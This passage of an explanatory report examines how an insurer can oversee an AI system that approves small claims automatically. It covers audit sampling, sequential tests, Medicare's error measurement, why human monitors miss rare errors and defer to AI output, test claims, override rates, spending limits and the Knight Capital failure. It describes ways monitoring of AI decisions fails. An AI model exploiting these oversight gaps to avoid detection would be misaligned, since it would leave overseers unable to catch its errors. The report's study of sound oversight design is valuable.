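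The $500 approval limit also makes the statistics easier, because no single claim can contain a very large error. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* warns that financial errors are mostly zero or small but can occasionally be large, which makes some common approximations very inaccurate.

The method is much worse at finding underpayments. The less the system pays on a claim, the less likely the claim is to be selected. A wrongly refused claim can't be selected because nothing was paid on it, so the insurer needs a separate sample to find these errors.

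### How long a rise can go unnoticed

Suppose the example insurer knows that its error rate is 3% and wants to detect a rise to 4%. If it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (80% power), it would have to audit about 2,000 claims. If it audits 1% of its claims, or 100 a month, that takes 20 months, during which it would overpay about 2,000 more claims than at the 3% rate.

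Larger rises show up much sooner:

| New error rate | Audits needed | Time at 100 audits a month | Extra overpayments by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2,000 | 20 months | $300,000 |
| 5% | 540 | 5 months | $160,000 |
| 6% | 260 | 11 weeks | $120,000 |
| 10% | 60 | under 3 weeks | $60,000 |

The smallest rise in the error rate in the table costs the most because the audit takes so long to detect it. A sudden failure that pushes the error rate to 10% is easier to deal with than a slow decline in accuracy.

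These figures are optimistic. If auditors find only 60% of overpayments, a rise from 3% to 4% looks like a rise from 1.8% to 2.4%, and detecting it takes about 3,400 audits, or nearly three years. The insurer may also not know the old rate exactly. If it has to estimate both rates from samples of equal size, it needs about 4,200 claims in each sample.

A 1% sample takes 20 months to detect a rise in the error rate from 3% to 4%. Auditing 10% of claims would shorten this to two months, but at $20 a claim it would cost $240,000 a year, more than the $180,000 a year that the rise costs. The $20 is based on a quick review, and a proper audit probably costs more. A 1% sample costs $24,000 a year and still catches larger failures within weeks or months.

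### Reading the results as they arrive

An insurer that audits 100 claims a month won't want to wait until it has audited 2,000 to check the results. But each time it applies the ordinary 5% test to the results so far, it risks another false alarm. If it tests every month for 20 months, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in five.

Sequential tests solve this problem by allowing repeated looks. One kind works like a bet against the error rate still being 3%. The insurer starts with an imaginary $1. Each overpaid claim multiplies the stake by 4/3, the ratio of a 4% chance to a 3% chance, and each correct claim multiplies it by 96/97. If the rate really is 3%, the bet is fair, since 0.03 × 4/3 + 0.97 × 96/97 = 1. Someone making fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, however long they play. The insurer can therefore check the stake after every audit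 and raise an alarm when it reaches $20. If the rate is still 3%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

If the rate is 4%, the stake takes about 1,900 audits on average to reach $20, hardly better than the fixed plan. But if the rate is 6%, it takes only about 400, and the insurer doesn't have to guess the size of the rise beforehand. The insurer can also save audits by stopping when the evidence favours 3%. In the version the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the insurer would raise the alarm if the stake reached $16 and accept the 3% rate if it fell to 21 cents. With the same error chances as the fixed plan, this takes about 1,200 audits on average if the rate is 4% and 940 if it is 3%.

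The rate may stay at 3% for a year and then rise. By then the stake will typically have shrunk to about 18 cents, and it has to recover before it can trigger an alarm. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart avoids this delay by resetting the stake to $1 whenever it falls below that amount. Resetting makes false alarms certain eventually, so the insurer has to decide how often it can tolerate them. With the alarm at $20 and 100 audits a month, a standard approximation gives about one false alarm every nine years and a delay of about 13 months in detecting a rise to 4%.

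Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, apply the betting idea to a fixed set of payments, such as last year's $24 million. The auditor wants to estimate what share of the money is misstated, and chooses in advance how narrow the interval around the estimate must be and how much risk of error to accept. For each possible share, such as 1%, 2% or 3%, the auditor places a separate series of bets that it is wrong. If the accepted risk is 5%, the auditor discards a share once the bets against it have turned $1 into $20. The remaining shares form an interval that is valid after each payment is checked, so the auditor can stop as soon as it is narrow enough.

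An auditor who samples can check fewer claims by accepting some risk that the estimate is wrong. To be certain that the estimate was within two percentage points, the auditor would have to check claims that account for 98% of the money.

Shekhar and colleagues also use AI to choose which payments to audit. In one design, a payment's chance of selection depends on its size and on an AI system's prediction of its error. In another, the predictions only help adjust the estimate, and the calculation gives them less weight if they are unrelated to the errors auditors find. Bad predictions then lengthen the audit but don't make the interval wrong. In the paper's simulations, choosing payments by size, or by size and prediction, was noticeably more efficient than giving every payment an equal chance.

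Payments on small claims are similar in size, so most of the gain would have to come from the predictions. Predictions from the model that approved the claims might add little, because it would be confident about many of the claims it got wrong. Shekhar and colleagues also assume that an audit always reveals the correct amount. If the example insurer's auditors found only 60% of the overpaid money, the interval would narrow around 1.35% when the true figure was 2.25%.

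### How Medicare measures its errors

Neither Lemonade nor Allianz gives an error rate in its descriptions of its system. Allianz's dashboards can't replace an audit, because unless someone decides a claim again, its outcome is only what the system approved. Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, provides a much fuller public record.

Medicare's fee-for-service part, which pays hospitals, doctors and suppliers for each service, pays most claims without anyone first reading the medical records. The government relies on automated checks because there are so many claims and medical reviews are expensive, according to a federal payment-accuracy page, *Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS)*. In the *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, only 30 of 24,974 sampled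 items billed by doctors, laboratories and similar providers had codes for the two kinds of review that involve a person.

CMS measures errors by reviewing a stratified random sample of about 37,500 claims a year. An independent contractor asks for the medical records, which providers should send within 45 days, according to CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)*. Reviewers then decide whether each payment met Medicare's rules on coverage, coding and billing. CMS may recover overpayments and repay underpayments. The first national measurements, from 1996 to 2002, used about 6,000 claims, too few to give separate rates for different services or contractors.

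For 2025, reviewers examined 37,651 claims, and CMS estimated that 6.55% of $439.9 billion in payments was improper, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.9% to 7.2%. Overpayments came to $27.9 billion and underpayments to $1 billion. CMS adds the two to calculate the rate. Until 2003, the government subtracted underpayments from overpayments, a method that would have made the 2025 rate about 6.1%.

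The latest improper payment rate for fee-for-service Medicare is 7.32%, or $33.96 billion, according to Hospice News' *Improper Fee-For-Service Medicare Payments Rise to $33B* (2026). That is 0.77 percentage points higher than in 2025, but payments may not have become less accurate. The margin of error in 2025 was about 0.6 points, and if it was similar in 2026, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 0.85 points between the two years. The measurement is also slow, since the 2026 rate was published in November and covers claims from July 2024 to June 2025, which were by then 16 to 28 months old.

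Samples of similar size can give estimates of very different precision. Reviewers examined 8,750 hospital inpatient claims and put the improper share of the money at 3.1%, with an interval of 2.8% to 3.5%. They examined almost as many claims for medical equipment and supplies (8,650), but put the improper share at 24.1%, with an interval of 16.7% to 31.6%. That margin of more than seven points either way is much wider than the one point or so that the formula for a simple random sample of claims would give, probably because some sampled claims represent far more money than others. An insurer that uses a stratified or dollar-based sample needs to calculate its intervals with a method that fits that design.

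According to AAPC, an American trade body for medical coders, CMS permanently cut the yearly sample from 50,000 to 37,500 claims starting with the 2025 measurement. If nothing else changed, this would widen the margin of error by only about 15%, which may be a reasonable trade for reviewing a quarter fewer claims.

Medicare runs targeted audits alongside the random sample. In one programme, contractors review 20 to 40 of a provider's claims, explain any errors to the provider and repeat the process for up to three rounds. This may reduce errors, but CMS still needs the random sample to estimate the national error rate.

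### Is missing paperwork an error?

The main objection to the Medicare figure is that much of it reflects missing paperwork. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, explains that improper payments include those where the information is insufficient to tell whether the payment was proper. In 2025 such cases made up most of the total:

| Reason | Share of improper payments |
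|---|---|
| Insufficient documentation | 53.0% |
| Service not medically necessary | 15.3% |
| No documentation | 12.0% |
| Wrong billing code | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.5% |

A hospital may have given a patient the right treatment but failed to send a doctor's order or an X-ray. If CMS left out the two documentation categories, the 2025 improper payment rate would fall from 6.55% to about 2.3%. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) states that improper payments are not a measure of fraud.

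The rate therefore depends on how much paperwork a programme demands. GAO's *Medicare and Medicaid* (2019), a report by Congress's auditor, found that the two programmes required different documents for some of the same services, and that this contributed to substantially different error rates. Bloomberg Law's *Medicare Made $23 Billion in Improper Payments in 2017, GAO Says* (2019) gives the rates for insufficient documentation as 6% in Medicare and 1.3% in Medicaid. This gap is weak evidence that Medicare was more careless with its money.

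The measured error rate probably also depends on how strictly reviewers apply the rules. Medicare's reported error rate jumped from 3.6% in 2008 to 12.4% in 2009, almost entirely because reviewers found more cases of insufficient documentation and unnecessary treatment. Hospitals and doctors are unlikely to have become that much worse in one year, so stricter reviewing is the likelier explanation. An insurer that changes its audit rules should apply both the old and new rules to the same sample for a while, so it can tell whether a change in the error rate comes from the software or the auditing.

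Still, CMS has a good reason to count missing records as errors. If it ignored them, a provider that had billed for treatment it never gave could avoid detection by not replying. The figure may also be too low in one respect, because a fraudulent claim with complete and convincing records would pass review. CMS warns that the payments it counts as correct could include fraud that reviewers missed.

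The fairest solution is to report the unclear payments separately. The federal payment-accuracy page has a category for money that an agency can't classify as proper or improper. Medicare fee-for-service has $0 in that category for 2025, so the undocumented payments appear as known errors.

An insurer that approves small claims automatically should have fewer unclear cases than Medicare, because its customers upload their receipts and photographs before it pays, while Medicare's reviewers have to ask providers for records. The insurer's auditors will more often have a complete file that may not be genuine.

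## What a person who only monitors can catch

An audit can take months to detect a rise in errors, so an insurer also needs someone to watch the system day to day. At the example insurer, this person's screen shows the number of claims approved so far that day, the amount paid compared with the total limit, the average payment for each product and the share of claims referred. An alert appears when one of these figures leaves its usual range, or after an event such as a third payment to the same bank account in a week. The person monitoring can also open any claim file.

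A monitor can spot large faults quickly from these totals. If the software stopped subtracting the $100 deductible, the average payment would rise from $200 to about $300, and the monitor could notice within hours. Smaller problems are much harder to see. If the error rate doubled from 3% to 6%, the average payment would rise by only $4.50. If payments have a standard deviation of $120, chance alone would move the average for a day's 329 claims more than $6 from its usual level on about one day in three.

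The monitor also needs the power to act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes three kinds of overseer for an AI system that assesses job applicants. The person handling an application may ignore the AI's assessment and make their own. Someone who watches the system as a whole may warn the others or switch the assessments off, and compliance staff may also propose repairs. A claims monitor is mostly the second kind, and might pause automatic approval for one product, lower its limit or send a group of claims to reviewers. The insurer should check that the monitor can do these things, because TechDispatch (2025), a European data-protection briefing, describes it as a common mistake to assume that human operators have the authority to decide and a suitable way to override the system.

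### A short hold before payment

When the software pays a claim in seconds, a person who only monitors it can't prevent that payment. They can correct the process or pause the system, but this affects only later payments.

A hold between approval and payment would let the monitor stop incorrect payments before they go out. Suppose a software update at 9 a.m. makes the system ignore every deductible, and the monitor notices at 11 a.m. If claims arrive evenly around the clock, the system will have approved about 27 by then. Without a hold, the insurer has to ask those customers for money back, but with a 24-hour hold, the monitor can cancel the payments and have the software recalculate them.

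A hold does not prevent the ten or so ordinary overpayments a day unless someone finds them. It also delays honest customers. If avoiding a delay is worth $5 a claim, as in an earlier example, holding every payment would cost $600,000 a year, more than the $540,000 of overpayments.

Holding only the claims that automated checks flag would be cheaper. If they flag 5%, someone has to look at about 16 claims a day. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on Brazil's instant-payment system, models a similar queue, in which an alert expires if no analyst reaches it in time. It assumes, without measured data, that analysts stop 50% to 85% of frauds depending on the type, wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate payments, and take a median of six minutes per case. At that pace, 16 claims would take about two hours.

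The insurer has to decide in advance what happens if nobody looks at a claim before the hold ends. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. For a claim, that should mean keeping the payment on hold and telling the customer, rather than refusing the claim.

### Eleven hours of claims a day

The example insurer approves 120,000 claims a year, or about 329 a day. If the monitor spent two minutes on each, a day's claims would take 11 hours, not counting alerts or breaks.

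The insurer could hire more monitors. Checking every claim for two minutes would take 4,000 hours a year and cost $160,000 at $40 an hour, or $1.33 a claim. Overpayments average $4.50 a claim, so the checks would cover their cost if they stopped about 30% of the overpaid money. But the insurer would have to hold payments until the checks were done, and two minutes may be too short to catch 30%.

The nearest evidence on very short checks comes from a Los Angeles court. Companies that buy unpaid debts sue the debtors there, most of whom never respond, and the court can then grant a default judgment. Staff spend about four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in files that average 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) re-examined 188 of the judgments the court had granted. They found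 that 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and that in 10% the court should have awarded less. Their own trained assistants took about 14 minutes a case.

Like claims reviewers, the court's staff check a demand for money against supporting documents, and nobody objects if they approve too much. A $200 insurance claim has a much shorter file, so a reviewer may be able to check more of it in two minutes.

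A monitor could instead read a few claims properly. With an hour a day, they could spend ten minutes on each of six claims, or 1.8% of the total. At a 3% error rate, they would see an overpaid claim about once every six days, and would have to recognise it after reading more than 30 correct ones.

### Rare errors and wandering attention

People find this kind of work difficult. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on searches in which 10% or 50% of the trials contained a target. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

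People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if they have just started work. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage for target objects. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a later paper on the same problem in cancer screening.

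Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people become readier to answer that nothing is there, so they miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms. This shift was about as large for professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners as for novices. Rarity didn't make people reliably worse at telling a target from other objects. In most of the rare-target conditions, 2% to 5% of searches contained a target, close to the example insurer's error rate.

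Studies in this field have found that people can miss 30% or 40% of what they are looking for, up from 10%, solely because it is rare. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors in a training exercise, where half the claims are wrong, might therefore catch only 60% or 70% at work. The insurer should measure its reviewers' catch rate with errors as rare as they are in real claims.

The true effect may be smaller, because small studies in the analysis tended to report the most extreme results, possibly because journals published striking findings more readily. The effect was also larger when experimenters told people after every search whether they were right, which claims staff rarely find out. In some sorting tasks without such feedback, people did the opposite and began to count more things as belonging to the rare category. A reviewer who seldom sees fraud might also start treating innocent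 claims as suspicious.

Alerts have the same problem, because real faults are rare too. Suppose the monitor's screen tracks 20 figures, each with a 1% chance of a false alert on any day. If two real faults also trigger alerts in a year, the monitor will get those two and about 73 false ones. More than 97% of alerts will then be false, and the monitor will learn to expect that each new one is too. Computer security teams face a more extreme version. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large organisation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts came from real attacks.

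### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems the machine didn't flag. Missed problems are the greater danger for a monitor, who may take a morning without alerts as proof that the morning's payments were correct.

The most relevant experiment for overpayments involved more than 1,300 Greek teachers. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed them a student's work with a deliberately wrong grade, and told some that a teacher had given it and others that an AI had. When the grade was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from an AI gave revised marks that were 22% further from the correct one than those who believed it came from a teacher. When the grade was too lenient, the label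 made no detectable difference. Overpaying a claim is a lenient error, so this is mildly reassuring for the insurer but worse for customers, since reviewers may be slower to correct an AI's underpayments. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work. An insurer discourages staff from finding errors if its software lets them approve a payment with one click but requires a written explanation for a refusal.

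Reviewers can also make less effort when the AI is confident. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that participants tried less hard when the AI was confident. Participants also gave its predictions too little weight overall, partly because they overrated their own judgement. If claims reviewers behave the same way, they will check claims marked "97% confident" least carefully, even when the model is overconfident and wrong.

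Evidence from finance is thin, partly because of secrecy. *AI under supervision* (2024), from the German research institute HIIG, explains that lenders treat the human part of credit decisions as a business secret. The best available study tested 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany, who made lending and hiring decisions with AI advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that participants followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one, which suggests they didn't detect the bias or didn't act on it. However, bias is visible only across many decisions, while a claims reviewer can often find a missed deductible in a single file.

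### How far the experiments resemble claims work

A claim file stays on the screen until the reviewer closes it, whereas Mackworth's double jump was over in a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes medical screening from the older vigilance research in the same way, because experts can look at a medical image for as long as they like. Reading claim files is therefore closer to the baggage experiments. Watching a screen of changing totals is closer to Mackworth's task, although a well-designed alert stays visible until someone responds.

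Claims work is harder than searching bags for weapons in one respect, because a weapon is either in the picture or not, while the evidence of an overpayment may be outside the file. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes this difficulty among 36 people who oversaw an AI agent writing software. They ran tests and inspected the results but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely. A claims reviewer can likewise reread a forged receipt several times without obtaining the evidence that would expose it.

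Volunteers also have less reason to be careful than employees do. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the decisions. The evidence of bias was much weaker among specialists doing realistic work, and all four studies that found no bias tested such specialists.

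Even specialists sometimes give up a right answer, though. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in an image was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate and could change their answer. They changed it to match the AI's in 67 of 560 assessments. In 29 of these the change corrected a mistake, and in 38 it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make such errors more frequent, but it made them larger.

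These results are good evidence that a monitor will miss many rare errors, but they don't reliably show how many. The example insurer's 60% catch rate is plausible for a careful review, but a monitor skimming files could catch far fewer.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that weak oversight can be worse than none. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, some require that a person have discretion over the outcome, and some require "meaningful" oversight.

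Green first argues that people can't reliably do what these policies expect. They defer to wrong outputs and often override the wrong cases. American judges, for instance, have frequently overruled algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Training and explanations don't solve the problem, and explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

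Green concludes that requiring oversight makes a faulty system seem acceptable without correcting it. Officials adopt an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected, because a person is supposed to catch its mistakes. When it fails, that person takes the blame instead of the leaders who chose the system. An insurance director might likewise dismiss doubts about the claims software because "someone monitors it", although that person would need 11 hours a day to glance at every claim.

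Green's evidence concerns people who judge each decision as an algorithm makes it, so it applies more directly to claims reviewers than to someone watching totals. But the warning about false security applies even more strongly to a monitor, who doesn't judge most claims. Two executives at the insurance broker Marsh McLennan make a similar point in an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They add that periodic oversight may be enough when a chatbot helps someone find a form, but that approving a reimbursement may require a person in the process, which would rule out automatic approval of claims.

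Green's evidence may be too pessimistic about well-designed oversight. Worledge and colleagues had 66 law students check real court files, and gave half the students an AI assistant that quoted the relevant passages. Averaged across the legal requirements, the assisted students' accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher, and they worked 26% faster. They were also slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on most requirements, and they caught most of its mistakes. In cases where the court should have reduced the award, its equivalent of an overpayment, the assisted students found 17 of 18 defects and the others found 11. But the students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, which is more than the court's staff have.

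Another reply is that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases, according to HIIG's study of credit decisions. This is a good reason to refer unclear claims to people, but it doesn't show that a monitor will find errors among claims the software classified as clear.

The replies show that oversight can work, which Green's argument allows for. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that their particular form of oversight works, and to publish it for approval before they use the algorithm. Public approval suits a government better than an insurer, but the demand for evidence suits both. An insurer that counts on its monitor to reduce losses should be able to say what share of errors the monitor finds.

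### Testing reviewers with known bad claims

Airports already measure how well their screeners catch threats. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts an image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly score falls below the standard have to take more training.

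Such tests may also improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes in 250 searches, only 10% of which contained one. Adding 50 searches with known targets, followed by feedback, helped students find more of the real targets without noticeably more false alarms. The benefit appears to come from making targets seem more common, but it was mostly limited to targets like the inserted ones. Test claims with missing deductibles will probably make reviewers better at finding missing deductibles but not forged receipts, so the insurer needs several kinds of test claims.

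Becker and colleagues list other remedies that failed, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. The failure of forced waiting casts doubt on software that simply disables the "approve" button for 30 seconds. Having two people search has given mixed results. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted test images did no better than having two people screen each scan, but a second reviewer would cost the example insurer another $20 a claim.

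Test claims are much cheaper. A reviewer who takes half an hour per claim decides about 16 a day. Adding one bad test claim a day would cost $20 and raise the share of wrong claims they see from 3% to about 9%. The payment service must block any payment on test claims, and the insurer must leave them out of its error statistics. Some test claims should be valid but look odd, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing everything suspicious.

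The insurer can test the person monitoring by showing a false rise in average vet payments on their screen and timing their response. This tests their actual job better than asking them to find one bad receipt.

### Rotation and deciding before seeing the AI's answer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes moving people between tasks, so that long exposure to an AI doesn't tire them or make them passive, and having them regularly do the work without it. These suggestions are sensible, but the paper doesn't present them as tested remedies. In insurance, regular practice would also help to preserve the skill of deciding claims. Claims Journal's *The Adjuster's Year Ahead* (2026) points out that new claims handlers used to learn on the simple files that AI now takes over. In ten years, an insurer may have few monitors who have ever decided a small claim themselves. An insurer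 could give every monitor a few dozen claims a month to decide from start to finish.

A reviewer can also decide the claim before seeing the AI's answer, as auditors do. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that this reduces over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate the problem, since the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* had already given their own estimates when the AI changed their minds. Deciding first may also make people too reluctant to change their answers. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of the American public and the United States Military Academy, participants answered before seeing an AI's advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

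Deciding a claim before seeing the AI's decision takes as long as a full review, so it can't speed up the checking of 329 claims a day. It suits the few claims that the monitor reads in depth. When the monitor and the AI disagree, a colleague can decide the claim without seeing either answer, as in an audit.

### What a low override rate means

IMDA advises organisations to track how often people reject or change an AI's decisions, since a low override rate may mean that they approve everything without thinking. But the rate will also be low if the AI is rarely wrong. Leaving aside wrongful refusals, the override rate is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers catch, so very different departments can report the same figure:

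| | Accurate system, careful reviewers | Poor system, careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate before review | 1% | 6% |
| Share of errors caught | 90% | 15% |
| Override rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Errors missed in 10,000 claims | 10 | 510 |
| Test claims caught out of 20 | about 18 | about 3 |

Inserted test claims can distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones because the insurer already knows that every test claim is wrong. Twenty are plenty for this, and at one a day they take about a month. Detecting a small change, such as a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50%, would take about 150. As with audit results, dividing the override rate by the catch rate gives a rough estimate of the system's error rate, here 1% or 6%.

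A low rejection rate can hide errors. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the Los Angeles court rejected none on the grounds that Worledge and colleagues checked, but they found that six had defects serious enough for rejection. Someone who saw only that there were no rejections could not have told whether all 92 requests were sound.

An insurer shouldn't set a target for how many decisions reviewers override. If reviewers have to change 5% of decisions and the system is wrong on only 1% of claims, most of their changes will replace correct decisions with wrong ones, which harms customers or the insurer.

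IMDA treats short response times as a possible sign of fatigue or automation bias, but the law students with the AI assistant were faster and more accurate. Very short times are more informative, because someone who approves a claim in eight seconds when its documents take a minute to read hasn't reviewed it. IMDA also suggests looking for people whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. This works only if the insurer assigns claims at random, because someone who handles mostly storm damage may have good reasons to override the system more often than someone who handles vet's bills.

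## How repeated faults are contained, and when the system's authority should change

A repeated fault is one defect that makes the system decide many claims wrongly in the same way. Suppose a software update raises the example insurer's error rate from 3% to 30% and nobody notices for 14 days. The system approves about 4,600 claims in that time and overpays about 1,240 more of them than usual. At $150 each, the fault costs about $186,000 beyond the usual loss, about a third of what the insurer normally overpays in a year. All of these payments could be within the $500 approval limit.

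### One model or thirty handlers

If human handlers each decided 16 claims a day, the insurer would need about 30 of them to decide all 120,000 claims. Suppose each handler has a 2% chance in any year of developing a bad habit that makes 30% of their decisions wrong for 14 days. One such lapse costs about $6,200, so the average loss across 30 handlers is about $3,700 a year. A software fault costs $186,000, so software with the same 2% yearly chance of a fault also loses about $3,700 a year on average.

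The software's bad years would be much worse, though. The handlers would cost the insurer more than $12,400 in only about 2% of years, while the software would cost nothing in 98% of years and $186,000 in the other 2%.

This comparison makes the handlers look better than they are, because their mistakes are partly shared. They learn from the same manual, and a misleading sentence in it could lead all 30 to overpay. But some of them would probably read the sentence differently or ask a colleague, and the disagreement would expose the problem. When a single model handles every claim, there is no such disagreement. In the *InsClaimBench* tests, one model misjudged the same property rule in 77% of cases.

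Software is easier to repair. The insurer corrects the defect once, whereas it would have to retrain each handler and reread their old files.

### Total limits and automatic stops

The example insurer pays about $66,000 on an ordinary day, so it might set a daily total limit of $100,000. The payment service adds up the day's payments and stops when the next one would push the total over the limit. Even if every payment were wrong, the insurer could lose no more than $100,000 a day.

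The insurer can also limit the number of payments per hour. Suppose a fault disables the check for earlier payments on a claim and sends the same $180 every second. Without a limit, the insurer would pay $648,000 in an hour. The daily limit would stop the payments after about nine minutes. A limit of 60 payments an hour, about four times the average, would stop them after one minute, with $10,800 paid.

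After a stop, the service should hold new claims or refer them to people, but it should not refuse any. If a day's delay costs $5 a claim, as in earlier examples, a needless one-day stop costs about $1,600. The fault described above costs about $13,300 a day, so stopping for a day while someone investigates is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above about 12%.

However, spending limits miss many faults. The rise in the error rate to 30% would increase daily payments from $66,000 to about $79,000, well below the $100,000 limit. A fault that sent every payment to the wrong bank account wouldn't change the total. But a storm that tripled the number of honest claims would increase daily payments to $197,000 and reach the limit around midday. A $75,000 limit would probably catch the rise in errors, but a busy Monday might trigger it too.

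To catch faults that leave the total unchanged, the insurer needs stops based on accuracy. It can run a fixed set of test claims through the live system every hour, with payments blocked, and stop automatic approval if an answer changes. If the bicycle claim comes back as $280 instead of $180, the system has failed to subtract the deductible. The payment service's checks for duplicates and unfamiliar bank accounts will catch some other faults. Test claims won't reveal faults in situations they don't cover, so the insurer still needs audits, which can take days to detect even a large rise in errors.

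### Getting the money back

Once the insurer has fixed the fault, it can run the corrected software on the 4,600 affected claims and list those whose payment would change. People should check a sample of this list before anyone contacts customers, since the correction may also contain a mistake.

Payments to the wrong account are the most urgent, because the bank is more likely to recover the money before the recipient withdraws it. The insurer should also pay underpaid customers the difference without waiting for them to complain.

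Recovering a single $150 overpayment is rarely worth the effort, but when a fault repeats, the insurer can handle all the cases together. Suppose a letter and its follow-up cost $15 per customer and 40% of customers repay in full. The insurer would spend about $19,000 and get back $75,000, a net recovery of $56,000, or 30% of the loss. Both assumptions are guesses, and customers may resent a demand for money they accepted in good faith and have already spent. An insurer that counts on recovery will probably set its total limit too high.

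### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented failure of this kind comes from share trading. On 1 August 2012, a fault that ran for about 45 minutes cost the American stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how this happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

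Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had once stopped this code when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter and did not retest the old code. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old code's switch. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

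When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran the old code and kept sending orders that Knight had already filled. It made over 4 million trades from 212 small customer orders. The loss averaged about $115 a trade, less than the example insurer's average overpayment.

Knight had chances to stop it. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior employees then saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't linked to an automatic stop. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or generate alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

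Staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which then began to run the old code as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. An insurer should stop automatic approval before its engineers start looking for the cause.

Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when it mistakenly used test data in live trading. According to the SEC, it fixed that specific problem without asking whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

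A claims system is less dangerous than Knight's software in one respect, because it pays only when a customer files a claim, unless it duplicates payments. Knight's software could create trades as fast as exchanges accepted them. But Knight's fault was easier to contain because it caused an enormous rise in volume. An enforced spending limit would have stopped it, but that kind of limit would not stop the insurer's 30% fault.

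### The American rule on trading limits

Knight had broken an existing rule. The SEC adopted it in 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges, and it appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011). A broker must have controls that reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a pre-set credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders that exceed size or price limits, individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

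The rule doesn't apply to insurance claims, but each requirement has a close equivalent. An insurer can set total limits for each household and for the whole company, an approval limit per claim, an hourly limit and a check for duplicate invoices. The most useful feature to copy is the timing of the controls, which act before an order leaves the broker. Knight's main monitoring tool, by contrast, showed positions only after the trades.

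The rule sets no amounts. Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings, reports that SEC staff guidance from 2014 leaves the threshold to the broker's "reasonable business judgment". A broker can therefore nominally comply with a threshold so high that it never stops anything. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that supervises American brokers, lists unreasonable thresholds among the failings FINRA has found.

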